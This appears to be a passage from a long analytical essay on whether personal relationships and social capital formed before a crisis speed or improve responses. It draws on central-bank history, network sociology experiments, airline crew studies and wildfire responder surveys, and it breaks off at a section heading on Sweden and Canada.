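# Personal relationships and social capital formed before a crisis: how much they affect the outcome

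## The claim that relationships formed before a crisis improve the response

People who manage emergencies, from disaster officials to central bankers, often say that knowing their counterparts beforehand made the difference. Social scientists study this as social capital, meaning the help, information and trust that people or groups can draw on because of their relationships. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, gives a typical account. In the 1980s he and another young economist, Mervyn King, had adjacent offices as visiting professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By 2008 King was governor of the Bank of England. Looking back with King in the BBC's *'Focus and teamwork' got Bernanke through 2008 crisis*, Bernanke said their earlier relationship "was useful" when they worked together in the crisis.

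Bernanke's word "useful" is modest, since he did not claim there that the two central banks agreed sooner than they would have if their leaders had been strangers, or that either economy suffered less. Both men also credited their shared intellectual values, which two economists can hold without having met.

David Richardson, then acting head of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, put it more strongly, telling a congressional panel that emergency management "relies on personal relationships", according to the Kiowa County Press. He was defending the response to the Texas floods of July 2025, which killed 135 people, and said he could see nothing his side had done wrong. Several panel members questioned that. Richardson had a record to defend, which gave him a reason to praise the relationships behind it, so his statement alone isn't enough to establish the claim.

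### Three claims that can come apart

"Relationships matter in a crisis" runs together at least three claims:

1. The speed claim: people with a pre-existing tie (a relationship formed before the crisis in which they use it) make contact and reach agreement sooner than people without one.
2. The outcome claim: such ties improve what finally happens, so that fewer people die, say, or a town recovers sooner.
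3. The building claim: someone who deliberately creates ties in advance, through joint exercises or regular meetings, gets faster agreement or better outcomes as a result.

Relationships can speed up a response without improving it, since two friends can quickly agree on a mistake. Bernanke warned that the small world of monetary policy is at risk of groupthink, and gave this as a reason why committees often make the decisions. Relationships can also improve a response by slowing it, as when a trusted colleague talks a minister out of a hasty announcement.

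Practical advice depends on the claim that building relationships before a crisis improves the response. After Hurricane Katrina, Government Executive's *Social Capital* (2005) urged federal managers to form informal and standing relationships with the people they might later have to deal with. Daniel Aldrich, a political scientist who studies disaster recovery, similarly holds in *The Importance of Social Capital in Building Community Resilience* that communities must build social capital before the crisis hits.

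The Bernanke–King friendship is awkward evidence for the advice to build relationships before a crisis. It began by chance, because of where their offices were. Bernanke put the chance that they would later face a global crisis as heads of their central banks at "zero or less", so no planner in the 1980s would have introduced them for that purpose. Perhaps the field is so small that whoever ran the Federal Reserve in 2008 would have known some of his counterparts anyway. This argument is weaker where nobody can guess who will hold which post. Relationships arranged for a purpose may also be worth less than those that form on their own, so evidence about old friendships does not automatically apply to programmes for creating new ones.

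### What social capital is

*Social Capital* (Portes, 1998), a review of the sociological literature, sets out the definitions that most later work uses. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu defined social capital as the sum of the actual or potential resources that come with a durable network of mutual acquaintance. The American sociologist James Coleman defined it by its function, as whatever aspects of a social structure make certain actions easier for the people or organisations within it. The political scientist Robert Putnam defined it as features of social organisation, such as networks, norms and trust, that help people cooperate for mutual benefit.

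Bourdieu's concept of social capital has an advantage here because it separates a relationship from the resources it gives access to. Portes gives the example of two students who ask their relatives for tuition money. One gets a large loan and the other gets nothing, but the second student's family may be just as willing to help and only poorer. Likewise, a friendship with someone who had no dollars would not have helped a bank that was short of them in 2008.

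Putnam applies social capital to whole towns and countries, which risks circular reasoning. On Portes's reading, Putnam explains good government in some Italian cities by their civic virtue, then identifies civic virtue by citizens' cooperation and leaders' honesty. A historian of a crisis can make the same mistake by inferring from two leaders' cooperation that they trusted each other, then using that trust to explain the cooperation. Avoiding this requires evidence of the tie that predates the crisis and is separate from the cooperation, such as an old letter or a shared corridor at MIT.

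A crisis manager who already has ties to others might save the time that strangers spend on checking and bargaining. Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, describes New York diamond merchants who hand one another bags of stones to inspect in private, with no formal insurance against stones being swapped. They can do this because they share family, neighbourhood and synagogue, and a cheat would lose all of these. Without such ties, the trade would need expensive bonds and insurance, or would not happen. Coleman also compares favours to credit slips, which a person who has helped others can call in later. However, he cautions that social capital that helps with some actions may be useless or harmful for others.

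Disaster researchers usually sort social capital into three forms. The UNC School of Government's *The Primacy of Social Capital for Community Resilience* takes its definitions from Aldrich and Michelle Meyer. Bonding ties join people who are emotionally close, such as family and friends. Bridging ties connect acquaintances across social divisions such as class or race. Linking ties connect ordinary citizens with people in power. In an interview with Richard Heinberg, *Social capital and community resilience* (2026), Aldrich says bonding gets people through the first night, bridging brings help from outside, and linking gets the authorities to pick up the phone.

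The scheme comes from the study of neighbourhoods and fits senior officials less neatly. Bernanke and King had similar training and outlooks, which suggests bonding, but led institutions in different countries, which suggests bridging. Network theorists distinguish strong ties (close and trusting) from weak ones (slight acquaintance). They pay special attention to brokers, who connect groups that would otherwise have little contact.

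### Trust in a person and trust in an office

Interpersonal trust is confidence in a particular person, while institutional trust is confidence in an office or organisation and can survive a change of staff. *Bankers' Trust*, Sahasrabuddhe's history of central-bank cooperation over the past century, opens with a case in which the person seems to have mattered a great deal.

In the mid-1920s Benjamin Strong, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, arranged a credit with Fernand Hautain, governor of Belgium's central bank, to help stabilise the Belgian franc. Hautain had not told Strong that the Belgian bank had yet to secure its autonomy. When Strong found out, the loan fell through. He complained less about the figures than about "the way the situation was being handled". Louis Franck replaced Hautain in October 1926. Montagu Norman, governor of the Bank of England, liked Franck and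 vouched for him to Strong, and the central banks quickly arranged a new credit.

Sahasrabuddhe reads this as evidence that personal trust decides who gets help. It is good evidence that Strong cared about personal trust, but the trust in Franck was new. Franck had only just taken the post, and his tie to Norman was an emergent tie, one that forms during the crisis itself. The older relationship was between Norman and Strong, and because of it Strong gave weight to Norman's new impression of Franck. If trust can form that fast, knowing every counterpart for a long time matters less than the general claim implies, at least for people who have a well-placed friend to vouch for them.

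Rules are the usual alternative to personal trust. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, describes modern central bankers as a "brotherhood" whose members know the limits of personal politics and often try to write rules. But clear rules are hard to follow when a central bank has conflicting goals. Sahasrabuddhe's argument depends on the related point that in a crisis leaders can no longer find answers in the normal rules and fall back on people they know.

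### Channels between governments, and the case of AI

Governments have several ways to stay in contact with one another, some of which depend more on particular people than others. A back channel is a private line of communication between adversaries outside normal diplomatic channels, and it often runs through individuals whom both sides believe. A hotline is a standing link between government offices, so it still works after everyone who set it up has left. Track-two dialogues are regular talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments; when serving officials join, diplomats call the talks track 1.5. Such dialogues are among the clearest attempts to act on the claim that building relationships before a crisis improves the response.

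The claim also matters for transformative AI, which means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments and companies would have to make important decisions fast in the short time just before it, called the crunch period. If earlier relationships speed agreement and people can build them on purpose, people would need to build them before that period begins. But the same effort would do more good in a hotline or a treaty if the response depends mostly on offices and rules.

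### What to measure

Two possible measures are the time from the first alarm to first contact between the parties and the time from contact to agreement. Both need a fair comparison. In the introduction to *Bankers' Trust*, Sahasrabuddhe notes that loans from the International Monetary Fund can take a long time to negotiate when days and even hours count. Direct credits between two central banks are faster. One such credit is the swap line, in which one central bank lends its currency to another against the other's currency. But swap lines are quick partly because only two parties have to agree, so a test of whether relationships add speed would compare swap lines between central bankers who already knew each other with swap lines between those who did not.

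Quality of information is harder to score, though it may be where ties help most. The test is whether a counterpart passed on facts that were true, complete and early enough to use, and Hautain failed it. In a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, a central banker valued regular meetings and phone calls with Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, and others for helping them keep up with developments. The remark dates from the crisis, so memory is less likely to have distorted it. However, the meetings came with the job, so the benefit may have come as much from the institutions as from the friendships.

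Deaths are the simplest measure of a disaster's outcome. Measuring the speed of recovery first requires a definition of recovery. Aldrich (2018) describes a resilient community as one that can anticipate, absorb and manage shocks and return efficiently to daily activities. Researchers sometimes count the aid that survivors receive, but aid is an input to recovery. If the total amount of aid is fixed, one village's better connections may just divert money from another village.

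Whether relationships formed before a crisis improve the outcome can depend on whose outcome is measured. In the Heinberg interview, Aldrich says that tight neighbourhood solidarity sped recovery after the Tokyo earthquake of 1923 but also contributed to mob violence against Korean residents. Researchers who measured only the speed of rebuilding would count that solidarity as a success and miss the violence.

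### Rival causes

Even a fast response between old friends may owe little to the friendship. Sahasrabuddhe lists the explanations that scholars of finance have usually preferred, among them the balance of power, rules and norms, national and financial interests, existing economic links and shared policy views. For crises in general, four rivals need ruling out:

- Shared interests: two governments that both stand to lose from a bank collapse have reason to cooperate whether or not their officials like each other.
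- Formal authority: a person with the legal power to act can act quickly, and a person without it may have many friends and still be unable to help.
- Money: rich places can afford repairs, and rich countries have more to offer a lender.
- Existing rules: a plan or agreement written years earlier may already specify whom to call and what to do.

All four causes could have been at work between the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England in 2008, which had strong reasons to talk whoever led them. Separating these causes from personal ties is difficult because some of them also create ties. Central bankers get to know one another because they hold powerful posts, and those posts also give them the means to help. Their authority may therefore explain both the friendship and the help. Shared beliefs are even harder to separate from ties, since people befriend those who think as they do and also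 come to think like their friends.

Portes asks researchers to define social capital separately from its supposed effects, show that the social capital existed before those effects, control for other factors that could explain both, and trace where the social capital came from. He was writing about communities, but these precautions suit the study of crises just as well.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

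In an experiment, the researcher randomly assigns who has a relationship before the crisis. Some teams might spend an afternoon together before a simulated emergency while others meet for the first time when it starts. With enough teams, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill, interests and everything else, so a difference in results suggests that the earlier meeting had an effect. This directly tests whether building relationships beforehand improves the response. The setting is less realistic than a real crisis because an afternoon together can't reproduce a thirty-year friendship, and participants don't risk real losses such as the failure of a bank.

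A natural experiment relies on an outside event that gave ties to some people and not to others for reasons unrelated to the crisis. The MIT offices would make a good one if there were several hundred such pairs, assigned without regard to their shared interests, but there is only one pair. A sudden death in office can serve the same purpose, since it removes a tie and leaves the institution in place, but only if little else changes at the same time.

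With a regression, an analyst compares many cases and estimates how outcomes vary with ties among cases that are otherwise alike on the factors measured. Aldrich worked this way with 225 neighbourhoods and hamlets in Japan, India and New Orleans, accounting for wealth, damage and aid, among other things. The danger lies in whatever the analyst did not measure. Suppose that recovery really follows

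$$R = a + bT + cU + \text{noise},$$

where $T$ is the strength of ties and $U$ is the competence of local leaders, which nobody recorded. A regression of $R$ on $T$ alone gives, on average, $b + cd$, where $d$ is the amount by which $U$ rises with each unit of $T$. If competent leaders speed recovery and also attract strong networks, then $c$ and $d$ are both positive and ties look more powerful than they are. They would look helpful even if $b$ were zero.

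A case history, which follows a single crisis through letters, recordings and interviews, is often the best way to learn how a tie worked, for instance whether a particular phone call changed a decision. But it is poor evidence of what would have happened without the tie, and hindsight and the choice of memorable cases can mislead. In the case of the Belgian credit, for example, a historian who attributed the second loan to the change of governor would have to show that nothing else the lenders cared about had changed since the first, especially the autonomy of Belgium's central bank.

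## Theory and experiments on strong ties, weak ties and brokers

An experimenter can run the same simulated crisis many times and change only who knows whom, whereas a historical event such as the Belgian credit of 1926 can't be repeated with a different governor. Which relationships to change depends on a theory of how relationships help, and the main sociological theories imply conflicting advice for a crisis manager.

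### Weak ties and news

Mark Granovetter made the best-known argument for the value of slight acquaintances in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973). He judged a tie's strength by the time two people spend together, their emotional closeness, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. His central hypothesis is that the stronger the tie between two people, the more their circles of acquaintance overlap. If Anna is close to both Ben and Carla, Ben and Carla will probably meet. Because a strong tie tends to produce other links alongside it, it is rarely the only link between two groups. Weak ties don't have this tendency, so most links between otherwise separate groups are weak.

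If someone tells a rumour to all his close friends and they do the same, many people hear it two or three times, since close friends share friends. Granovetter concluded that removing the average weak tie would therefore damage transmission more than removing the average strong one. This implies that in a crisis, an official with slight acquaintances in many agencies should hear of trouble sooner than one with a few close friends. Granovetter also suggested that in disasters it might be useful to distinguish a negligible tie, such as a nodding acquaintance, from no tie at all.

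Duncan Watts notes in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science* that Granovetter's paper is almost entirely qualitative, with no formulas and only a handful of statistics. A strong test came almost fifty years later, in *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022). Over five years, the networking site LinkedIn randomly varied its "people you may know" recommendations for more than 20 million users, so that some formed more weak ties than others. The users made about 2 billion new ties and took about 600,000 new jobs. Weaker ties led to more job moves, but only up to a point. When the researchers measured strength by the number of shared contacts, moderately weak ties helped most and the very weakest helped less. In less digital industries, strong ties led to more job moves than weak ones.

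The LinkedIn result is relevant to whether useful ties can be built deliberately, because an algorithm prompted these ties and they still had effects. But a job seeker mainly needs to hear about a vacancy, and the employer can take weeks to check the applicant. By contrast, a central banker who hears at midnight that a large bank is failing must immediately decide whether to believe the caller.

### Strong ties and closed circles

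David Krackhardt, who studies networks inside organisations, argued the opposite in *The Strength of Strong Ties* (1992). He claimed that severe change and uncertainty make people anxious, so they turn to those they trust. Such trust comes from frequent contact, affection and a shared history, which weak ties lack by definition.

Frequent contact alone doesn't ensure that people will support each other in a crisis. Krackhardt and Hanson (1993), in *Informal Networks*, advise managers to map separately whom employees consult, whom they talk to and whom they trust, because the trust map shows who will back whom in a crisis. They describe a computer company whose chief executive chose a man whom many colleagues consulted for technical advice to lead a task force. The group stalled, and the trust map showed that hardly anyone trusted him, so the chief executive added a better-trusted colleague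 as joint leader. A list of people an official has exchanged emails with could mislead in the same way.

Coleman's account of closed networks, which he uses to explain the trust among diamond merchants, adds a reason to trust people beyond liking them. In a closed network a person's contacts also know one another, so they can compare notes and punish a cheat together. Two finance ministers with many colleagues in common would both suffer for lying, even if they had met only twice. Coleman's theory predicts that members of such a network will agree quickly, whether or not the two negotiators are close. But by Granovetter's reasoning, they are also the most likely to hear stale news.

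### Brokers, over-reliance and lapsed ties

The sociologist Ronald Burt shifted attention from the strength of a tie to its position. A structural hole is a missing link between two people who both know a third. The third person is a broker, who hears different things from each side and can choose what to pass on. Burt found that managers with many structural holes in their networks were promoted earlier, though women and newly hired managers did not get the same advantage.

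Early promotion benefits the broker, but an organisation in crisis may suffer if the broker profits by keeping two departments apart. Li et al. (2024), in *Leadership in a Crisis*, distinguish leaders who create structural holes from those who bridge them by bringing unconnected people together. They argue that bridging leaders build more cohesive and more efficient communication networks. The advice to "have a broker" is therefore incomplete unless it considers what the broker gains by staying between groups. The same question applies to the brokers researchers have observed in wildfires.

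The sociologist Brian Uzzi studied New York clothing firms in the 1990s and found that close partnerships helped them only up to a point. Firms that worked closely with particular partners trusted them, got detailed information from them and solved problems jointly. Their risk of failure fell as they concentrated more of their business on close partners, but rose again beyond a certain level. A firm tied to only a few partners can miss news from elsewhere and is at serious risk if one of them collapses. Uzzi's results favour a mixture of close and arm's-length ties.

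A tie may also keep some of its value when nobody maintains it. Levin, Walter and Murnighan, in *Dormant Ties* (2011), asked more than 200 executives to consult people they had been out of touch with for at least three years about a current work problem. The executives rated the advice as more novel than what they got from current contacts, and where the tie had once been strong, much of the trust had survived. This suggests that former colleagues can offer both trust and new information, because they have since moved in different circles. It would also mean that relationships need less upkeep, since a phone call might be enough to revive a friendship from a posting ten years ago. However, the executives chose whom to contact, rated the results themselves and had time to wait for a reply.

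### Where the predictions conflict

Suppose a minister has one hour and can make three calls. Krackhardt's argument favours calling her closest allies, who will answer and speak frankly. Granovetter's favours calling acquaintances in three different places, who are more likely to know something she doesn't. The allies are the better choice if she already knows the facts and needs someone to commit money or troops, because that depends on trust. The acquaintances are better if she doesn't yet know what has gone wrong, since three allies who all read the same briefing would add little.

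People under stress may not make this choice well. On an older view, known as threat rigidity, people under threat take in less information, communicate through fewer channels and leave decisions to the centre. *Cross-Boundary Coordination under Organizational Stress* (Rubinstein, Martin-Rios and colleagues, 2008) contrasts this with the expectation that people who already have strong ties across departments will talk to more colleagues and depend less on the centre, most of all when the stress is unpredictable. The paper studies the tower from which Continental Airlines ran its Newark operations. The airline had seated staff from different functions together there, which is one practical way to create ties before a crisis such as a snowstorm.

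Evidence from finance fits the pessimistic view better. *Social Networks Under Stress* (2016), which Uzzi co-wrote, analysed millions of instant messages sent by staff at a hedge fund. When share prices moved sharply, the staff talked more to insiders and strong ties and relatively less to outsiders. The study covers only one firm, and the staff may have had good reasons to consult colleagues first. Still, if people turn inward under pressure, weak ties are less useful in a crisis than they appear on a network map made in normal times, because people may never use them.

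### Krackhardt and Stern's simulated crises

Krackhardt and Stern (1988) asked where in an organisation strong ties should lie, rather than whether strong or weak ties are better. A crisis creates uncertainty, and departments tend to respond by protecting themselves just when they most need to cooperate. Friendships deepen this division if they all lie inside departments, whereas friendships between departments give people on both sides someone they trust. Krackhardt and Stern therefore predicted that organisations with more friendships across departments would handle crises better. They also argued that someone has to design this pattern, because people left to themselves mostly befriend those they work beside.

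They measured the pattern with what researchers now call the E-I index:

$$\text{E-I} = \frac{E - I}{E + I}$$

Here $E$ is the number of external ties, which join people in different units, and $I$ is the number of internal ties. With 12 external and 4 internal ties, the index is $(12 - 4)/(12 + 4) = 8/16 = 0.5$. It runs from −1, when every tie is internal, to +1, when every tie is external. Three external ties and one internal tie also give 0.5, because the index measures the balance between external and internal ties, not their total number.

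A positive score doesn't necessarily mean that people prefer to make friends outside their unit. Imagine an organisation of $n$ people in equal units of $m$. Each person has $m - 1$ possible friends inside the unit and $n - m$ outside it. If friendships formed at random, the expected index would be

$$\frac{(n - m) - (m - 1)}{n - 1} = \frac{n - 2m + 1}{n - 1}.$$

For 32 people in four units of eight, the score expected by chance is 17/31, or about 0.55, so a score of 0.5 would be slightly below chance. With two units of 16, the expected score is about 0.03, and 0.5 would show a strong tendency to form friendships across units.

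The same problem appears on a much larger scale in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (Josephs, Peng and Crawford, 2022), a study of one month of email among Microsoft's employees. The company's index was 0.53, and all but one of its 88 teams scored above zero. Yet on average about 9% of pairs within a team had exchanged an email, against 0.2% of pairs from different teams. The index was positive because each employee had far more colleagues outside the team than inside it. Counting the volume of email, not just the number of links, lowered the average team's score from 0.58 to 0.15 and put 21 teams below zero. Anyone who uses the index to judge readiness for a crisis should first compare it with the value expected by chance. An email is also a much weaker sign of trust than a friendship.

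To test their prediction, Krackhardt and Stern had students run simulated organisations and then put those organisations through crises. They assigned students who were already friends to different units in the structure they called optimal, and to the same unit in the "natural" structure, since friends tend to work together when nobody plans otherwise. Across six trials, the organisations with friendships between units responded to the crises significantly better.

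This is the most direct experimental evidence that pre-existing ties matter when several units have to coordinate a response. The friendships predated the crisis, and the researchers chose where to place them, so the organisations' success can't have caused them. This avoids the circularity that Portes found in Putnam's account of Italian cities.

The evidence is limited, however. The networks Krackhardt and Stern reported had only 25 to 36 people. People in one organisation also affect one another's results, so the effective sample size is closer to six, the number of trials, than to the number of students. If each trial gives one comparison and the two structures are equally good, the cross-unit structure would win all six by luck one time in 64, and at least five about one time in nine. A significant result from six trials therefore needs a very consistent or very large advantage. Such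 a result makes luck an unlikely explanation, but gives only a rough idea of how much the friendships would help elsewhere.

Both kinds of organisation in the experiment contained friends, so the result doesn't show that friends do better than strangers. Moving friends into different units also adds friendships between units while removing them within units. The extra trust between units may have helped, or the units may merely have become less clannish. If the second explanation is right, a leader could get the same benefit by breaking up cliques, without introducing people to each other. The E-I index rises in both cases, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

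Krackhardt and Stern tested only one of the four propositions they derived from their theory, and no close replication seems to exist. Krackhardt and Martin Kilduff returned to the comparison in the chapter *Organizational Crises* (2008), arguing that networks left to form by themselves can be dysfunctional for the organisation. Surveys of working organisations have given mixed support to the underlying idea. In a sample of 20 organisations, Nelson's *The Strength of Strong Ties* (1989) found less conflict where a larger share of friendships crossed group boundaries. But Labianca, Brass and Gray, in *Social Networks and Perceptions of Intergroup Conflict* (1998), found that friendships across groups were unrelated to the conflict people perceived, while the presence of people who preferred to avoid each other did predict it. If they are right, repairing one bad relationship between departments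 may do more to reduce conflict than arranging several good ones.

A field study offers some evidence that ties affect speed. Reagans, Zuckerman and McEvily, in *How to Make the Team* (2004), found that project teams finished sooner when their members had dense ties within the team and a wide range of contacts outside it. The study covered ordinary projects and did not assign ties at random, but this combination is close to what Uzzi recommended.

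### Friends and strangers in small groups

Other experiments do compare friends with strangers. In *Group Composition and Decision Making* (1996), Gruenfeld, Mannix and colleagues gave three-person groups a murder mystery to solve. The groups consisted of three people who knew one another, three strangers, or two acquaintances and a stranger. The researchers gave every member of some groups all the clues, and in other groups they gave each member an important clue that the rest lacked.

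Groups of strangers did better when everyone had the same information, but groups whose members knew one another did better when each had to contribute something the others didn't know. A plausible explanation is that people more readily share odd or unwelcome facts with someone they know. This matters in crises because the facts usually start out scattered: a regulator knows one bank's books, a central bank knows who has been borrowing, and a foreign government knows what its own banks are hiding. Once everyone has the facts, friends seem to gain little from their friendship and may agree too easily, a danger that psychologists study as groupthink.

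Wider research on friendship groups has found similar results. *Interpersonal Relationships and Task Performance* (Jehn and Shah, 1997) compared friends with acquaintances in 53 three-person groups, and the friends did better at both a decision task and a manual one. *Friends With Performance Benefits* (Chung, Lount and colleagues, 2018) pooled 26 studies with 1,016 groups and found that groups of friends outperformed groups of acquaintances by 0.31 of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen group of friends would beat a randomly chosen group of acquaintances about 59% of the time. Friends did better when the aim was to produce a lot, but there was no clear difference when the aim was high quality. These findings are fairly encouraging for the speed claim and much less so for the outcome claim.

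A later experiment separated the shape of a network from friendship. In *Facts and Figuring* (2015), Shore, Bernstein and Lazer linked participants in 16-person networks and had them work out the details of an imaginary terrorist attack. In tightly clustered networks, where a person's contacts were also in contact with one another, participants gathered more varied facts but proposed less varied theories. This complicates the opposition between Coleman and Granovetter, since the clustered networks were better at collecting information in this experiment.

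Most of these studies used relationships that people had formed for their own reasons. *Schmooze or Lose* (Morris, Nadler and colleagues, 2002) comes closer to testing whether someone can build a useful tie on purpose. In this experiment, some students had a short, friendly phone call with a stranger before negotiating with them by email. Those students felt more rapport and reached better deals. A single call takes very little effort, and it helped even though negotiators have opposed interests, as governments often do. But the call took place just before the bargaining, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last for years.

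### Crews who had just flown together

*Crew Factors in Flight Operations III* (1986), the most realistic of the simulator experiments, was originally designed to study fatigue. Foushee, Lauber and colleagues ran it for NASA with 20 volunteer airline crews. Each crew flew a full simulated flight, and partway through, a mechanical fault sharply raised its workload. Half the crews flew two or three hours after finishing three days of short, frequent flights, and the other half flew after at least three days off.

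The tired crews performed better. An expert observer rated them higher on several measures that matter for safety, and they also communicated more. The researchers found that pilots at the end of a trip had usually just spent several days working together, and this recent shared experience seemed to more than make up for their fatigue.

The advantage appeared despite a handicap, and it took days of joint work rather than years of friendship to produce. Joint exercises might achieve as much. However, the researchers had assigned rest, not acquaintance, and examined acquaintance only after seeing the results. The crews just off a trip had also flown more recently, so some of their advantage may have come from individual practice. With only 20 crews, it is hard to separate the effects of acquaintance and practice.

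Real accidents offer a rough check. In a 1994 review of serious airline accidents involving crew error, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that 73% of the crews whose schedules it knew were on their first day together, and 44% were on their first flight together. These figures have to be compared with how often crews are on their first day or flight together, because if airlines changed crews every day, all accidents would happen on a first day. If crews stay together for three or four days, chance would put only a quarter to a third of accidents on the first day, well below 73%. But the Safety Board had schedules for only about 15 crews, so the figure could easily have been rather different.

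### From students and pilots to heads of institutions

Like crisis leaders, the pilots were trained professionals working against the clock, and they knew that their competence was being tested in the simulator. But two pilots want the same thing, since they will land or crash together. They share a cockpit and a checklist, and neither has to persuade a parliament. The heads of two central banks may want different things, and each answers to a different public. Evidence that familiarity can help pilots coordinate therefore doesn't show whether it would help rivals make concessions.

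Krackhardt and Stern's students were less experienced than pilots, but their situation was structurally closer to a crisis between institutions, because they belonged to units whose immediate interests could diverge. However, a student who trusted a friend in another unit risked only a bad result in a game, while a governor who trusts a foreign counterpart may risk billions of dollars and his job. The governor also has lawyers and staff who can stop him from acting on his feelings, or at least slow him down. These differences could make friendship matter less among leaders, or more, if they will say certain things only to someone they are sure won't leak them.

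Evidence from companies suggests caution about the benefits of personal trust. In *Does Trust Matter?* (1998), Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone studied buyers and suppliers of electrical equipment, and measured a buyer's trust in the supplier's representative separately from trust in the supplier as an organisation. Trust in the organisation was associated with easier negotiations, less conflict and better performance, regardless of how much the buyer trusted the representative. The data are correlational and come from routine business, but the people studied were acting for institutions, unlike almost all the laboratory participants.

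Few experiments have deliberately changed public officials' networks. In *Strategies of Network Intervention*, Siciliano and Whetsell (2021) examined the 555 publications that cited a leading 2012 article on such interventions. Only five were in public administration, and just one of those directly concerned an intervention. A useful trial could involve deputy officials rather than heads of state. A government could randomly assign deputies from several agencies to train together or separately, then run the same surprise exercise a year later and time how long they took to share information and agree. The year's delay matters because the phone call in the negotiation study and the three days of flying came immediately before the test.

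## Network studies of responders to 9/11, Hurricane Katrina and wildfires

Large wildfires come closer than most emergencies to a trial of whether prior relationships matter, although nobody assigns the relationships at random. They happen every summer, so researchers can survey responders about whom they already knew. In the United States, a big fire also brings in an incident management team from outside the area, which takes charge and has to cooperate with sheriffs, fire chiefs, foresters and county officials its members may never have met. The team uses the Incident Command System, a standard set of roles and procedures that puts agencies under a single chain of command.

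### Acquaintances and strangers at three wildfires

Nowell and Steelman (2015), in *Communication under Fire*, examined pairs of responders at three large fires in the western United States. How well two people had known each other beforehand was a better predictor of how often they communicated during the fire than whether they had similar jobs or belonged to similar organisations. People who already knew each other also reported fewer problems.

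Communication was worst between strangers in similar positions, even worse than between strangers from different kinds of organisation, according to the Northwest Fire Science Consortium's *Communication Under Fire* (2016), a research brief on the study. One possible explanation in the brief is that people in similar positions assume they see a situation the same way. Two fire chiefs might both call a road closed, one meaning that residents can't use it and the other that fire engines can't. Either would probably have explained what they meant to a Red Cross volunteer.

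People in similar jobs may also have more to argue about, because their duties overlap. But those in similar positions who knew each other had the least trouble, so overlapping duties can't be the whole explanation. At least on a fire, sharing a profession doesn't seem to make up for not knowing each other.

These comparisons are between pairs of people at the same few fires. Everyone at a fire faced the same weather and worked under the same command procedures, so neither can easily explain why some pairs got on better than others. Differences between individuals might explain it, since a capable, sociable fire chief may have both more acquaintances and fewer misunderstandings.

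Another weakness is that the responders described their earlier relationships from memory after the fire had started, and a week of smooth cooperation can make a slight acquaintance seem like an old one. Three fires are also a small sample, and the consortium's brief ranks the influences on communication without giving their size.

### When slight acquaintance is no help

Nowell and Steelman (2025), in *The weakness of weak ties*, reduced the memory problem by using data on ties between leaders from both before and after disasters. Leaders who had been in touch only infrequently did no better together than those who had had no contact, although the leaders had expected a small amount of contact to help a lot. Weak ties were the most problematic relationships. Benefits appeared only above a certain level of contact, and in some cases extra contact then added less and less.

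If this holds generally, an official with time for 24 meetings a year might do better to meet two counterparts every month than to meet 24 counterparts once each. The usual advice to at least exchange business cards before a disaster would also seem rather weak.

It is less clear why a weak tie should be worse than none. One meeting might make two people confident enough to stop checking what the other means, without teaching them enough to guess correctly. Weak ties could also be a result of poor relations rather than their cause, since people who don't get on tend to avoid each other.

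The title of Nowell and Steelman's paper is a reply to Granovetter, but the findings don't refute him. He was writing about how people get news, whereas they studied how well leaders worked together. Phone records from 91,839 residents of Ya'an, China, where a major earthquake struck, fit his view better. Only 26.8% of the important ties that people turned to in the first burst of calls had been their strongest ties in normal times. Many had been weak or dormant and became strong afterwards.

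### Recording ties before anyone knows where the fire will start

Faas, Velez and colleagues, including Nowell and Steelman, explain in *Methodological considerations in pre- and post-emergency network identification and data collection* that few researchers collect data before an emergency because it takes so much work. Because nobody knows before the fire season which forest will burn, the team covered every at-risk county near a national forest in Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington. They listed about 2,500 people likely to lead a response and asked each person which of the others they knew personally, and which they trusted to go out of their way to help in a fire. About 53% replied.

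In the summer of 2013, 21 large fires in the area met the team's criteria. *Relational Risk Assessment and Management*, the project's final report by Nowell, Steelman and McCaffrey, describes a second survey, sent to 885 people who had worked on those fires. Of these, 58% replied. If answering one survey had nothing to do with answering the other, about 31% of people would answer both, and both members of a given pair would do so only about 9% of the time. People who ignore surveys may also neglect their colleagues, in which case the data would miss some of the worst relationships.

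The researchers had to update their lists every week for five months as people retired or changed jobs. Anyone who builds relationships for a future emergency faces the same turnover.

It is also hard to judge how well a response went. Nowell, Steelman and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective Matters*, found that responders at the same fire differed significantly over how well their network had performed. Incident management teams gave higher ratings than local agencies did, and people who thought one part of the response had gone badly tended to think the rest had too. Responders might also report fewer problems with friends simply because they judge friends more kindly.

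In *Understanding Information Exchange During Disaster Response*, Steelman, Nowell and colleagues (2012) proposed a narrower test, which they tried at a wildfire in 2009. They asked whether the people who needed a particular kind of information got it. The answers are still self-reported, but a sheriff is less likely to misremember whether he had the evacuation routes than to misjudge the whole response. Neither measure counts lives or homes saved, so the wildfire surveys mainly support the claim about speed.

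### The brokers people trust and the brokers they get

Knowing whom people trust before a fire is a poor guide to who will connect them during it. For *Patterns of preference and practice*, Faas, Velez and colleagues asked local leaders whom they would trust as a go-between with an incoming incident management team. In the 19 counties that later had fires, 45% of the leaders chose someone from their own type of agency. Fire services received 40% of all nominations, and federal land agencies, such as the Forest Service, received 13%.

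After the fires, the researchers asked who had actually helped people work with the incident management team. Only 3% named someone from their own type of agency. Federal land agencies now received 34% of the nominations, and another 34% went to members of the team itself, which means many people had no go-between.

Nowell, Steelman and McCaffrey conclude that communities are failing to use their most trusted brokers. They may be right, but the two surveys asked different questions. The later one asked about helpful people in the Forest Service and other "host and co-operator agencies", which may have steered respondents away from naming their own colleagues. The change also has a practical explanation, since fire chiefs were busy with the fire, while the Forest Service was often already involved because the fire had started on its land. An agency's position seems to have affected who became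 a broker more than earlier trust did.

These brokers don't seem to have gained by keeping groups apart, as brokers can in Burt's theory of structural holes. Many local responders dealt with the team directly, and participants rated the responses better where the host agency performed well.

Nowell et al. (2017) asked 25 senior American incident commanders which roles must be in contact for a response to succeed. The commanders described a closely connected core with looser links to everyone else. This is expert opinion and has not been tested against results, but it suggests that limited relationship-building should focus on the core.

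### Old and new ties in Sweden and Canada

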